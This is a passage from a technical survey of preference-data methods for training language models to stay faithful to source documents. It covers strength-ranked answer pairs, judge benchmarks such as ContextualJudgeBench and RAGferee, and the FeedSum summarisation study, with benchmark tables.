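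Geng and colleagues argue that the bad case is rare in high dimensions, where two random errors are nearly at right angles. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs satisfy the condition when there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

The assumption of a random draw transfers least well to language models. A larger model and a smaller one differ in systematic ways, such as how much detail they give, and a student trained on similar data may already be biased in the same direction. The theorem also assumes that a linear rule can label every point correctly, and its loss omits DPO's reference model and logistic function. Its guaranteed gain keeps growing with the gap between the teachers, whereas the gains in the Qwen experiments levelled off. The result shows how a student can learn from two teachers weaker than itself,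 but developers can't use it to predict whether a given pair of language models will teach faithfulness or style.

### Strength-ranked pairs in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI, which had released Tülu 3, soon used strength ranking in a full training recipe. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, including Think models, which write out their reasoning before answering, and Instruct models, which answer directly. Geng was a core contributor, so this is more a larger application of the idea than an independent test of it.

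For both kinds, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The developers filtered the chosen answers to remove problems such as claims to be a different model. They left the rejected answers unfiltered because mistakes in them might provide useful contrast. For Think, both Qwen models wrote out their reasoning. Few open models showed their reasoning at the time, so the developers could not easily gather answers from many models for a judge to compare.

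The Think data had 200,000 prompts. On a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 72.9, while further SFT on the chosen answers lowered it to 64.5. The largest gains were in competition mathematics and programming. The score on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions, fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks, well above the model in training, so this is not a case of learning from weak answers. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that SFT failed because the model had already trained on reasoning from even better sources. The result supports the narrower point that answers can be useful in pairs after copying them has stopped helping.

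For Instruct, the developers also wanted pairs labelled by a GPT judge. They first updated the OLMo 2 pipeline, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 and using newer models to write the answers. This gave no improvement over the old data. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that most of the newer models were so good that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed in quality. They then included weak models among those answering each prompt and used the worst answer as the rejected one. The table shows how each change affected a 7-billion-parameter development model.

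| Preference pairs | Average of 9 | MATH | LiveCodeBench (programming) | BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 51.9 | 65.5 | 17.9 | 47.7 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 | 71.3 | 12.7 | 55.6 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| GPT-judged, updated models | 55.4 | 72.2 | 14.7 | 51.2 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weak models added | 56.3 | 71.6 | 18.2 | 50.4 | 81.9 | 44.4 |
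| The same, with the worst answer rejected | 57.4 | 72.6 | 19.1 | 53.6 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
| Strength-ranked | 57.6 | 79.1 | 22.0 | 49.5 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| Strength-ranked and GPT-judged | 60.4 | 80.0 | 21.1 | 66.9 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

Strength-ranked pairs were better for mathematics and programming, while GPT-judged pairs did better on BIG-Bench Hard and IFEval. The mixture had the highest average, 2.8 points above strength ranking alone, and the developers used it for the final model. Around 70% of that gain came from BIG-Bench Hard, where the mixture scored at least 13 points more than either kind of pair alone. A jump of that size on one test is hard to explain as the sum of two separate benefits, so the higher average is weaker evidence than it appears that the two kinds of label complement each other.

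In both kinds of pair, the chosen answer tended to be longer than the rejected one. It was at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the strength-ranked pairs, and at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs. The developers therefore limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data. This lowered some scores, particularly in mathematics. But the developers preferred the shorter answers when they tried the models themselves, and later reinforcement learning worked better when it started from the model trained with the limit.

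The filter would not remove the problem with the observatory notice. The sentence about Saturn adds only about a dozen tokens. If Qwen3 32B included it and Qwen3 0.6B got the opening days wrong, the pair would pass the filter, and its label would reward both the correct days and the fact about Saturn, which is not in the notice.

More pairs did not always help. Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles peaked at roughly 75,000 to 100,000 strength-ranked pairs, while scores on competition mathematics were still improving at that point. Adding more programming prompts lowered programming scores. The subject of a prompt therefore doesn't reliably predict what a model will learn from a pair, and a developer can't assume that adding prompts with source documents will make the model more faithful to such documents.

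Olmo 3's own evaluation includes two tests in which the model looks things up. For SimpleQA it searches the web, and for LitQA2 it searches scientific papers. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's scores rose from 74.2 to 79.8 on SimpleQA and from 38.0 to 43.3 on LitQA2. Without the search tools, the final model answered only 3.3% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so nearly all its correct answers depended on what it found. These tests count correct answers, though, and don't check whether the retrieved text supports everything else in the response. (FaithConflict examines Olmo 3's faithfulness directly.)

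### Surface cues and safety

Safety is a useful comparison for faithfulness because a stronger model is not necessarily safer. Geng and colleagues tested whether their models refused harmful requests and resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Tülu-3-8B-SFT scored 90.1 on jailbreak resistance. Its score fell to 74.7 after DPO on the pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, and to 79.1 after DPO on the original Tülu 3 pairs instead.

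One possible reason is that the labels favoured the model that was easier to jailbreak. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 57.6 for resisting jailbreaks, against 71.1 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 3-billion-parameter Llama resisted jailbreaks better than the 1-billion-parameter one, and training on its answers still lowered the score to 82.0. Geng and colleagues suspect that the Tülu 3 prompts, which all these datasets share, were also partly responsible.

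In *More is Less* (April 2025), Wang, Chen and colleagues had reported a much larger effect when they paired a strong model's answers with those of the model in training. They trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset, using several kinds of preference pair. They sent each model 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The middle column below gives the share of responses with the worst rating. The last column gives the share without a standard refusal phrase, a cruder measure of harmfulness. Both columns are averages over the six models, calculated from the paper's figures.

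| Preference pairs | Worst harm rating | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | 54% | 77% |
| A larger open model's answer over the model's own | 55% | 85% |
| Best over worst of answers from 11 models, picked by a reward model | 22% | 36% |
| Best over worst of the model's own answers, picked by a reward model | 14% | 54% |

By contrast, the kind of pair made almost no difference to scores on five general benchmarks. Those scores come from separate training runs on general prompts, so they don't show that the unsafe models kept their general abilities.

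Wang and colleagues attribute the poor safety results to superficial differences between the two answers. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could tell the chosen answers from the rejected ones with almost no errors. A model can lower the loss by learning to sound like GPT-4o, without learning which requests to refuse. When both answers came from the model itself, they were harder to tell apart, and the loss fell slowly. Across the datasets, the safest models came from pairs whose answers were moderately easy to tell apart. When the answers were too alike, the labels may have contained too little information about safety.

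The researchers could not identify the cue. They tried three corrections on related pairs, in which the chosen answers came from the original safety dataset and the rejected ones from the model itself. Without correction, 51% of responses had the worst harm rating. The share was 49% when average lengths were matched, 60% when stray formatting was removed, and 53% when only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt were kept. A developer who controls only for length, as the Olmo 3 team did for its chat data, may leave other cues in place.

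The conditions also differ in how the preferred answer was chosen. In the two unsafe conditions, it was chosen by a rule, and nobody checked whether it was safer than the rejected one. In the other two, a reward model was used to check this. With the reward model, adding answers from ten other models raised the share of worst ratings from 14% to 22%, a far smaller difference than the one between 14% and 54%. By the measure based on refusal phrases, the mixed answers even led to safer models. Much of the harm may therefore come from labelling by rule, and only part from mixing answers from several models.

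Delta learning avoids one source of obvious cues, because both answers come from the same model family and neither comes from the model in training. Safety also didn't collapse in the Olmo 3 Instruct models after DPO. The overall safety score rose from 89.5 to 89.9 for the 7-billion-parameter model and fell from 92.1 to 88.9 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Their training data also included GPT-judged pairs and many safety prompts, so we can't tell from these scores how ranking answers by model strength would have done alone.

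## How accurately models judge answers against a source: ContextualJudgeBench and RAGferee

Strength ranking picks the chosen answer without reading it, so it can favour the faithful answer only by chance. A judge that reads the source could choose an answer for its faithfulness, if it can tell which answer the source supports. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability with ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 answer pairs. For each pair, the judge is given a request and a source document and has to pick the better answer.

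Xu and colleagues define "better" with four criteria in a fixed order. A later criterion counts only if the two answers tie on all the earlier ones. The table applies the criteria to invented answers about the observatory.

| Criterion | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, when the source lacks the answer | The notice gives no ticket price. | Entry is free. |
| Refusal, when the source has the answer | It opens on Friday evenings in October. | The notice doesn't give opening days. |
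| Faithfulness | It opens on Friday evenings in October, and the tour covers Saturn. | The same, plus "Saturn is the second-largest planet in the Solar System." |
| Completeness | It opens on Friday evenings in October, and the tour covers Saturn. | The tour covers Saturn. |
| Conciseness | It opens on Friday evenings in October, and the tour covers Saturn. | The same, plus a word-for-word quotation of the notice. |

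In the Tülu 3 recipe, a high helpfulness rating could make up for an unsupported fact. A fixed order prevents that, but it can also be harsh. "The tour covers Saturn" leaves out half of what the visitor asked, yet it would beat the answer with the extra fact about the planet's size. Developers who care more about coverage than about avoiding small unsupported additions would want a different order.

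### Human and model-made pairs

The benchmark has eight parts of roughly equal size. Five contain questions and three contain summaries. The sources include Wikipedia articles, search results, Stack Exchange posts, news stories and meeting transcripts, and the longest have nearly 10,000 tokens.

For all three summary parts, Xu and colleagues took summaries that people had already annotated and paired ones that differed clearly on a single criterion. They made many of the question pairs with language models instead:

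- For answerable questions, a model wrote a refusal to go with the good answer from an existing dataset.
- For unanswerable questions, a model wrote both the correct refusal and the invented answer.
- For faithfulness, a model wrote answers that were inconsistent with the source. Xu and colleagues reviewed these pairs by hand and added others from human annotations.
- For completeness, a model removed some of the content from a good answer and expanded the rest, so that length would not reveal which answer was worse.
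- For conciseness, a model inserted direct quotations from the source into a good answer.

One faithfulness pair concerns an article about the 2015 NBA draft. Both answers correctly report that the Minnesota Timberwolves had the first pick. The worse answer adds that the Los Angeles Lakers received the first pick for 2018, which a reader can't verify from the article.

### Consistent accuracy

Because the order of the answers can affect a judge's choice, Xu and colleagues run each judge on every pair in both orders and count the pair as correct only if the judge picks the better answer both times. Consistent accuracy is the share of pairs counted as correct. A judge that guesses at random scores 25%, since it has to be right twice. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 0%, since it is right in only one of the two orders.

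For reward models that score each answer separately, order makes no difference, so guessing gives 50%.

The two kinds of result are therefore hard to compare, but it is possible to work out how far apart they might be. Let $c$ be a judge's consistent accuracy and $s$ the share of pairs on which its verdict changes with the order. Its average accuracy over single comparisons is

$$a = c + \tfrac{s}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c \le a \le \tfrac{1+c}{2}$$

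because $s$ can't exceed $1-c$. A consistent accuracy of 55.3%, for example, could mean that the judge is right in anything from 55% to 78% of single comparisons. It may be better or worse than a reward model that scores 60%.

### Results by criterion

OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, had the highest consistent accuracy of the 20 models that Xu and colleagues tested, at 55.3%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 51.9%, and SFRJudge, a 70-billion-parameter model trained specifically as a judge, reached 51.4%. Letting judges use more computation before answering sometimes made them less accurate.

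*RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) added results for reward models that score each answer separately. Two of these are Skywork models trained on 80,000 general preference pairs. The last column gives results for the largest RAGferee model, which Coman and colleagues trained to judge answers against a source.

| Criterion | o1 | SFRJudge 70B | Skywork 8B | Skywork 27B | RAGferee 24B |
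|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Refusal, answerable | 96.0 | 87.6 | 92.8 | 88.8 | 92.4 |
| Refusal, unanswerable | 48.4 | 32.4 | 8.0 | 23.2 | 81.6 |
| Faithfulness, questions | 84.4 | 60.8 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 87.2 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 59.2 | 54.8 | 62.8 | 61.2 | 75.6 |
| Completeness, questions | 48.4 | 40.8 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 65.6 |
| Completeness, summaries | 63.7 | 53.4 | 72.9 | 69.7 | 65.3 |
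| Conciseness, questions | 15.3 | 44.7 | 52.5 | 43.5 | 76.5 |
| Conciseness, summaries | 27.0 | 36.1 | 48.4 | 49.6 | 57.0 |
| Overall | 55.3 | 51.4 | 59.4 | 59.7 | 75.2 |

The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 8.0% on unanswerable questions, so it preferred the invented answer to the refusal in 92% of those pairs. It scored 92.8% on answerable questions. The average is 50.4%, almost exactly the 50% a model would get by always preferring an answer to a refusal, regardless of the source. If the source didn't give a ticket price, this model would usually mark an invented answer such as "Entry is free" as chosen over a refusal.

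General preference training seems to have caused much of this. The Llama model that Skywork started from scored 43.2% on unanswerable questions when it compared answers directly, whereas guessing would score 25%. Coman and colleagues suggest that the usual preference data contains no examples in which refusing is better because the source is insufficient.

o1 was good at faithfulness for questions, with 84.4%, but reached only 59.2% for summaries. The difference could come from the way Xu and colleagues made the pairs. Models wrote some of the unfaithful answers to questions on request, and errors made on purpose may be easier to find than those that people had noticed in ordinary summaries. If so, the lower figure is the better guide to how a judge would perform on real training data.

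When judging the conciseness of answers to questions, o1 did worse than guessing. Many of the worse answers in this part of the benchmark contain added quotations from the source, which a judge could mistake for stronger support. A bias toward longer answers would also lead judges to prefer these worse answers.

### Judges from 2026

These scores are for models that developers have since replaced. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 newer and older judges, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. One of its tests was similar to ContextualJudgeBench, which it didn't use. The test used 1,500 questions from the 2023 benchmark HaluEval, each with supporting evidence, a correct answer and a hallucinated one. The judges saw one answer at a time and decided whether the evidence supported it.

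GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate on this test, but the better judges differed little. JEV, a commercial service that returns only a verdict and its probabilities, scored within about two points of GPT-6 Astra. JEV cost 4.4 cents per 1,000 judgments across the study's tests, compared with about $12 for GPT-6 Astra. JEV was 7 to 28 points behind on mathematics, code, logic and expert knowledge, where a judge has to work out the right answer.

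Checking a short answer against short evidence therefore no longer needs the strongest judge. Longer texts are harder to assess, at least without a reference. Every language model judge that Li and colleagues tested on such texts performed close to chance while reporting high confidence.

Some newer judges are also less affected by the order of the answers. JEV changed its verdict on 95 of 1,850 preference pairs when the answers were swapped, and GPT-6 Astra was the most stable judge in the study. Those pairs came from general benchmarks and had no source documents.

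Newer open models did poorly on ContextualJudgeBench itself, but mainly because of how the researchers used them. In September 2026, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, tested 14 open models with between 0.5 and 27 billion parameters. Before further training, these scored only slightly above the 50% baseline. The researchers didn't ask the models for a verdict. They used the probability that each model gave to an answer $r$ with $T$ tokens, after the prompt, source and question $p$:

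$$s(p,r) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(r_t \mid p, r_1,\ldots,r_{t-1})$$

Each token adds a negative log-probability to the score, so longer answers tend to score lower. If the average is −0.5 per token, a 10-token answer scores −5 and a 30-token answer scores −15, regardless of the source. Most of the models favoured shorter answers, and they did better on conciseness than on completeness or refusal. A model could recognise an unsupported claim when asked about it and still fail this test.

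Franzone and colleagues found that training an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model with DPO on 1,600 of the benchmark's pairs improved its results on refusal, faithfulness and completeness when they tested it on other pairs. Refusal improved most. But the training and test pairs came from the same benchmark, so the model may have learned some features of how Xu and colleagues constructed them.

### How RAGferee makes its labels

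Coman and colleagues wanted a reward model for answers based on retrieved documents. They had no suitable preference data, so they made some from MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset of about 800,000 search queries. Each query comes with ten short passages, labeled by whether they contribute to the answer.

1. They removed the queries that the dataset listed as having no answer, because these would make refusal too easy to learn.
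2. They looked for the full documents behind the passages in a separate collection. If the document behind any contributing passage was missing, they treated the query as unanswerable. The remaining passages were often still about the right subject, which made these cases harder.
3. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, sorted the queries by subject, difficulty and other features, and the researchers drew a balanced sample of 50,000.
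4. Models from seven families wrote answers.
5. DeepSeek-V3 classified each answer by whether it declined to answer, whether it addressed the query and whether the documents supported it. (The paper calls this last property factuality, but it corresponds to faithfulness.)
6. Fixed rules turned the classifications into pairs. For an answerable query, the chosen answer had to be relevant and supported, and the rejected one was either irrelevant or unsupported. For an unanswerable query, the chosen answer declined and the rejected one didn't.

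This gave 5,000 pairs, of which the researchers used 4,000 for training. They balanced how often each model's answers were chosen and rejected, which strength ranking doesn't do, so that a reward model couldn't simply learn to recognise one model's style.

A model produced these labels, as in the Tülu 3 recipe, but DeepSeek-V3 didn't have to decide which of two answers was better overall or weigh an unsupported fact against useful detail. For the unanswerable queries, it only had to recognise a refusal, because the researchers had determined when they built the dataset that the documents didn't contain the answer.

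That shortcut can also produce wrong labels. If an answer drew on two passages and only one document was missing, the other might still contain enough to answer the query. The rule would then reward an unnecessary refusal. Coman and colleagues did not compare DeepSeek-V3's classifications with human judgments, so the error rate is unknown.

### Where the improvement came from

They trained reward models with 7 to 24 billion parameters on the pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The largest reached 75.2% on ContextualJudgeBench. (Another table in the paper gives 75.5% for the same model, but the average of its eight scores is 75.2%.) Training on 500 pairs was enough to beat most of the general reward models, and training on 1,000 was enough to beat all of them.

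The best general reward model, the 27-billion-parameter Skywork, scored 59.7%, so the gain was 15.5 points. Almost half of the gain came from unanswerable questions, where accuracy rose from 23.2% to 81.6%, and about another quarter came from judging the conciseness of answers to questions. Accuracy in judging faithfulness rose by 10 points for questions and 14 for summaries, but accuracy in judging the completeness of summaries fell by 4.

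The three summary parts are a useful check because their pairs come entirely from human annotations. On these parts, the RAGferee model averaged 66.0% and the larger Skywork model 60.2%. A gain of about six points is still considerable from training on 4,000 pairs, none of which contained summaries. But the smaller gain suggests that the full 15.5 points overstate how much better the model would be at judging texts unlike its training data.

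The 75.2% also can't be compared directly with o1's 55.3%, because the baselines differ. For a fairer comparison, Coman and colleagues trained versions that read both answers and name the better one. Training raised their consistent accuracy from between 22.3% and 42.4% to between 46.8% and 53.9%, still below o1's. For faithfulness alone, o1 scored 84.4% on questions, which corresponds to between 84% and 92% of single comparisons, so it may well match or beat the RAGferee reward model's 87.2%.

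### Agreement between model judges

Franzone and colleagues applied a similar method to law and checked whether the choice of labelling model mattered. They started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. For each question they made three sets of passages that included the supporting passage and three that didn't. Four open models answered each question with each set, and gpt-oss-120b classified the 2,400 answers.

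An answer's faithfulness rating depends mainly on its conclusion. If the source doesn't support the conclusion, the answer counts as unsupported, while a smaller unsupported claim makes it only partially supported. The fuller answer about the observatory would therefore be partially supported and would lose to the plain one. Whether the legal conclusion is correct is a separate criterion.

The rules produced a preference in 1,220 of 3,600 possible pairs, and the researchers discarded the rest as ties. Three other model judges then classified all the answers independently. In pairs rebuilt from their classifications, the preference was the same in 91.7% of cases and reversed in 1.2%.

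The low rate of reversals is good evidence that the labels don't depend on the quirks of gpt-oss-120b, but weaker evidence that they are right, since different judges can make the same mistakes. As with RAGferee, the researchers also made the hardest decision themselves by removing the supporting passage.

The chosen and rejected answers in such labels often differed in length, and adding pairs with more balanced lengths gave much better reward models. The best mixture of legal and general pairs improved accuracy by up to 25.6 points on the legal benchmark, whose test set has only 156 pairs. Models trained mostly on Victorian law also improved on tests of American law, by 16.2 points in one case, so some of what they learned about using a source applied beyond one legal system.

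*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduces FaithJudge, a model judge that draws on a pool of hallucinations annotated by people. The paper comes from Vectara, a company that has run a public leaderboard of hallucination rates since 2023. According to Vectara, the annotated examples substantially improve automatic detection of hallucinations in summaries, answers and text written from structured data. People still have to annotate the pool, but a developer can then reuse the examples for many judgments.

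### Training and testing without the source

Coman and colleagues also trained reward models without showing them the documents. The 24-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ContextualJudgeBench fell to 56.9%, slightly below that of the general Skywork models. This result supports their view that preference pairs alone are not enough and that a reward model must learn to use the source.

The 18-point fall is the combined effect of two changes. Besides removing the documents, the researchers stopped using DeepSeek-V3's faithfulness classification to choose the pairs, so the model also lost the examples of relevant but unsupported answers.

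*RAG-RewardBench* (2024), an older benchmark, shows how a test can include sources without depending on them. It was the first benchmark for reward models that judge answers based on retrieved text. Its 1,485 pairs cover citations, refusals, conflicting sources and questions that need several documents. The original study tested 45 reward models on it. Coman and colleagues later ran several reward models on it twice, once with the sources and once without.

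| Reward model | With sources | Without sources |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM-2 20B | 68.7 | 65.1 |
| Skywork 8B | 71.6 | 67.1 |
| Skywork 27B | 74.1 | 70.0 |
| RAGferee 14B | 63.1 | 69.2 |
| RAGferee 24B | 61.5 | 67.9 |

The larger Skywork model lost only four points without the sources, and the RAGferee models improved. Coman and colleagues conclude that the benchmark mostly rewards general answer quality. They have an interest in this explanation, because their own models did worse on the benchmark than the general models. Even so, a model that is right 70% of the time without the sources must be using other features of the answers. Developers can check their own preference data the same way. If a model can predict most of the labels without the source document, training on those labels may teach little about faithfulness.

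### The same pairs judged with and without the source

*Style-Debiased DPO* compares scores made with and without the source text for 26,291 pairs of answers about long stories. GPT-5 mini scored how well the rejected answer agreed with the chosen one, from 0 to 1. In one version, it was given only the question and the two answers. In the other, it was also given the story and judged the rejected answer against it.

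| Agreement score | Without the story | With the story |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or higher | 89.2% | 57.6% |
| From 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.4% | 17.0% |
| Below 0.3 | 9.4% | 25.4% |

About 36% of the pairs that the judge had considered nearly equivalent fell below 0.7 in the version with the story. The paper attributes this to differences in nuance, causes and character descriptions that comparing the answers alone can't reveal. The share of rejected answers that counted as wrong (scoring below 0.5) rose from about 11% to about 33%.

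The source is not the only difference between the two versions. Without the story, the prompt told the judge to ignore differences in detail. With it, the prompt asked about motives, causes, important qualifications and missing details, so the judge had more reasons to lower a score. The paper then multiplied the score by

$$\min\left(1, \frac{v_l}{v_w}\right)$$

where $v_w$ and $v_l$ are the shares of words in the chosen and rejected answers that belong to runs of at least three words copied from the story. Suppose the share is 40% for the chosen answer and 20% for the rejected one. A rejected answer that the judge rated 1 would end up with 0.5, even if it was an accurate paraphrase.

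The 36% therefore combines the effects of the source, a stricter prompt and a penalty for different wording. All the scores came from a model, so the figures don't show which version was closer to the truth. A fair test would change only whether the judge saw the source, and would compare both sets of labels with human labels.

### Citations as a surface cue

Citations make an answer look as if it rests on sources, whether or not the sources support it. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studies how citations affect preferences between answers to scientific questions. It uses 12,249 human comparisons from the SciArena dataset and 169 from the ResearchQA dataset. The human judges had access to the cited papers, while the four open model judges saw only the answers and their citations.

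Hou and colleagues measured two properties of the citations. One was their number. The other was their diversity, calculated as

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. Four citations to four different papers give a diversity of 2. If three of the four go to the same paper, it falls to about 0.81. The researchers then used regression to estimate how each property was related to an answer's chance of winning, allowing for answer length and how much unique content it had.

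On SciArena, people were 1.8 points more likely to prefer an answer when its source diversity relative to the other answer was one standard deviation higher. They were 3.5 points less likely to prefer it when its relative number of citations was one standard deviation higher. The model judges favoured diversity more strongly, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. They disagreed about the number of citations, with one judge's preference falling by 12.8 points and two showing no clear effect.

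On ResearchQA, people also penalised answers by 10.1 points when the citations in the text did not match the reference list. The model judges showed no comparable penalty, although a mismatch can indicate an invented reference and is visible without opening any paper.

These are correlations, and the second dataset is small. To test the effect of citations more directly, Hou and colleagues changed only the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair. They replaced publication years with wrong past years or future years, or scrambled the words in the titles. Each change made all four judges less likely to prefer the answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points.

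The judges did not always penalize more obvious errors more heavily. Wrong past years lowered their preference more than future years did, although a publication date in the future is impossible. When the researchers swapped the web addresses of the references, so that titles no longer matched their links, preference fell by only 2 to 4 points. The text of the answer stayed the same throughout, so the judges were partly responding to how the reference list looked. They had no access to the cited papers, so they could not have checked whether those papers supported the claims.

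## Training summarisers on a model's faithfulness scores: FeedSum

RAGferee and the legal study used source-based labels to train reward models. Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, instead used such labels to train the model that writes the summaries. For FeedSum, their dataset from October 2024, they had 13 models summarise 14,000 documents, including news stories, medical papers, government reports, interviews and meetings. Three were older summarisation programs such as BART, and ten were language models such as GPT-4 Turbo. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct then scored about 125,000 of the summaries.

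### From sentences and key facts to a label

Each summary received three scores:

- **Faithfulness** is the share of its sentences in which the judge finds no factual error after comparing them with the document. Information that isn't in the document counts as an error.
- **Completeness** is the share of key facts that the summary contains. A key fact is a short statement of one fact. A model extracts the key facts from a summary that a person wrote for the same document.
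- **Conciseness** is the share of its sentences that contain at least one key fact.

In each pair, the chosen summary must average at least 80% across the three scores, and the rejected summary's average must be at least 20 points lower. This rule produced 92,000 pairs.

One pair comes from a radio report about a visit to Washington by Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari:

| Score | GPT-4 Turbo's summary | Mistral-7B's summary |
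|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 3 of 3 sentences (100%) | 1 of 4 sentences (25%) |
| Completeness | 3 of 5 key facts (60%) | 3 of 5 key facts (60%) |
| Conciseness | 3 of 3 sentences (100%) | 2 of 4 sentences (50%) |
| Average | 86.7% | 45% |

GPT-4 Turbo's summary scores above 80% and Mistral's scores 41.7 points lower, so GPT-4 Turbo's is the chosen summary and Mistral's is the rejected one. Among other errors, Mistral's summary mentions an attack on the US embassy in Islamabad that isn't in the report.

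GPT-4 Turbo lost part of its completeness score for leaving out that officials described the visit as private. This fact comes from the human-written summary and isn't in the transcript that the models had to summarise. A model could earn the point only by making an unsupported claim, so raising the completeness score can lower the faithfulness score.

The method would label the observatory answers correctly. If the key facts are the opening days and the subject of the tour, the plain answer scores 100% on all three measures. The fuller answer has two sentences, and the one about Saturn's size is neither in the notice nor a key fact. The fuller answer therefore scores 50% for faithfulness, 100% for completeness and 50% for conciseness. Its average is 66.7%, so it becomes the rejected answer.

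As with the Tülu 3 ratings, averaging can still rank the less faithful summary first. A summary that scores 40% for faithfulness and 100% for both completeness and conciseness averages 80%. It would be chosen over a completely faithful summary that scores 20% for completeness and 60% for conciseness, which averages 60%.

### Coarse and detailed feedback

To find out whether the detailed scores were worth the effort, Song and colleagues also labelled the summaries in three simpler ways. In the first two, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B each gave every summary a single overall rating from 1 to 5. In the third, Llama 3 70B rated faithfulness, completeness and conciseness separately on the same scale. The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on equal numbers of pairs from each method. The table shows the share of faithful sentences in the resulting summaries, according to two model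 judges and human annotators.

| Labels used to train Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 86.4% | 90.2% |
| One rating from Llama 3 8B | 83.6% | 84.3% | 86.8% |
| One rating from Llama 3 70B | 87.8% | 88.0% | 94.7% |
| Three ratings from Llama 3 70B | 88.9% | 88.1% | 92.5% |
| Detailed scores from Llama 3 70B | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.0% |
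| *Llama 3 70B itself, without this training* | 93.1% | 92.5% | 95.3% |

Labels from the weaker judge made the summaries less faithful. Asking the stronger judge for three ratings instead of one made little difference, and the human annotators found slightly more errors after training on the three ratings. Only the detailed scores clearly improved the summaries according to all three evaluators.

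Song and colleagues emphasise that their trained 8-billion-parameter model beat the 70-billion-parameter one. Every evaluator gave the smaller model a higher average across the three criteria, but largely because its summaries were more concise. On faithfulness alone, the human annotators scored the smaller model higher, GPT-4o scored it lower, and Llama 3 70B, which had also supplied the training labels, scored the two equally. The human result comes from only 70 summaries per model.

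The coarse ratings seem to have failed because they hardly distinguished one language model's summary from another's. Under them, language models wrote 89 to 95% of the chosen summaries, while the three older programs wrote 61 to 81% of the rejected ones. The labels were therefore close to a ranking of the summarisers by strength, even though the judge had read every summary. With the detailed scores, the older programs wrote 31% of the rejected summaries and 19% of the chosen ones. The detailed scores also had a higher rank correlation with human scores, at 0.65, compared with 0.59 for three ratings and 0.47 for one rating from the same judge.

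### One criterion or three, SFT or DPO

Song and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model on pairs chosen by one detailed score at a time, and used SFT to train it to copy the best summaries. Llama 3 70B judged the results:

| Training | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 58.3% | 45.0% |
| DPO, average of the three scores | 93.1% | 61.4% | 65.9% |
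| DPO, faithfulness only | 94.2% | 57.7% | 68.6% |
| DPO, completeness only | 84.6% | 64.0% | 43.8% |
| DPO, conciseness only | 87.7% | 49.3% | 89.2% |
| SFT, summaries with the best average | 89.4% | 55.1% | 57.2% |
| SFT, most faithful summaries | 90.3% | 54.5% | 53.6% |
| SFT, human-written summaries | 77.4% | 49.6% | 66.6% |

Training on faithfulness alone made summaries only about one point more faithful than training on the average did, and almost four points less complete. Training on completeness alone made the summaries less faithful than before. The average was a reasonable compromise for this model, although a developer who cared mainly about avoiding unsupported claims might prefer the faithfulness labels.

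SFT on human-written summaries lowered faithfulness by nine points, probably in part because some of these summaries contain facts that aren't in the document, like the remark about Zardari's private visit. SFT on the best model-written summaries improved faithfulness, but less than DPO did, and the model copied more phrases from the documents. The average share of new word sequences in its summaries fell from 70% to 59%, whereas DPO left it at 69%.

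An average can also hide a loss of faithfulness when developers compare training methods. KTO, a method that learns from answers labelled good or bad one at a time, averaged 73.0% across the three criteria, almost as much as DPO's 73.5%. But its faithfulness was 80.9%, well below the untrained model's, and a large gain in conciseness made up for the loss in the average.

### Comparing answers and correcting labels

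In the later *RAG-Reward*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) got source-based labels in another way, by having OpenAI's o3-mini compare two answers on hallucination, comprehensiveness and verbosity. For web questions, o3-mini also compared how well the answers named their sources. It was told to give more weight to hallucination and comprehensiveness, and then pick the better answer overall. Zhang and colleagues count anything that goes beyond the supplied text as hallucination, so that criterion measures faithfulness. But they set no exact weights, so o3-mini could still prefer a fuller answer with an unsupported claim.

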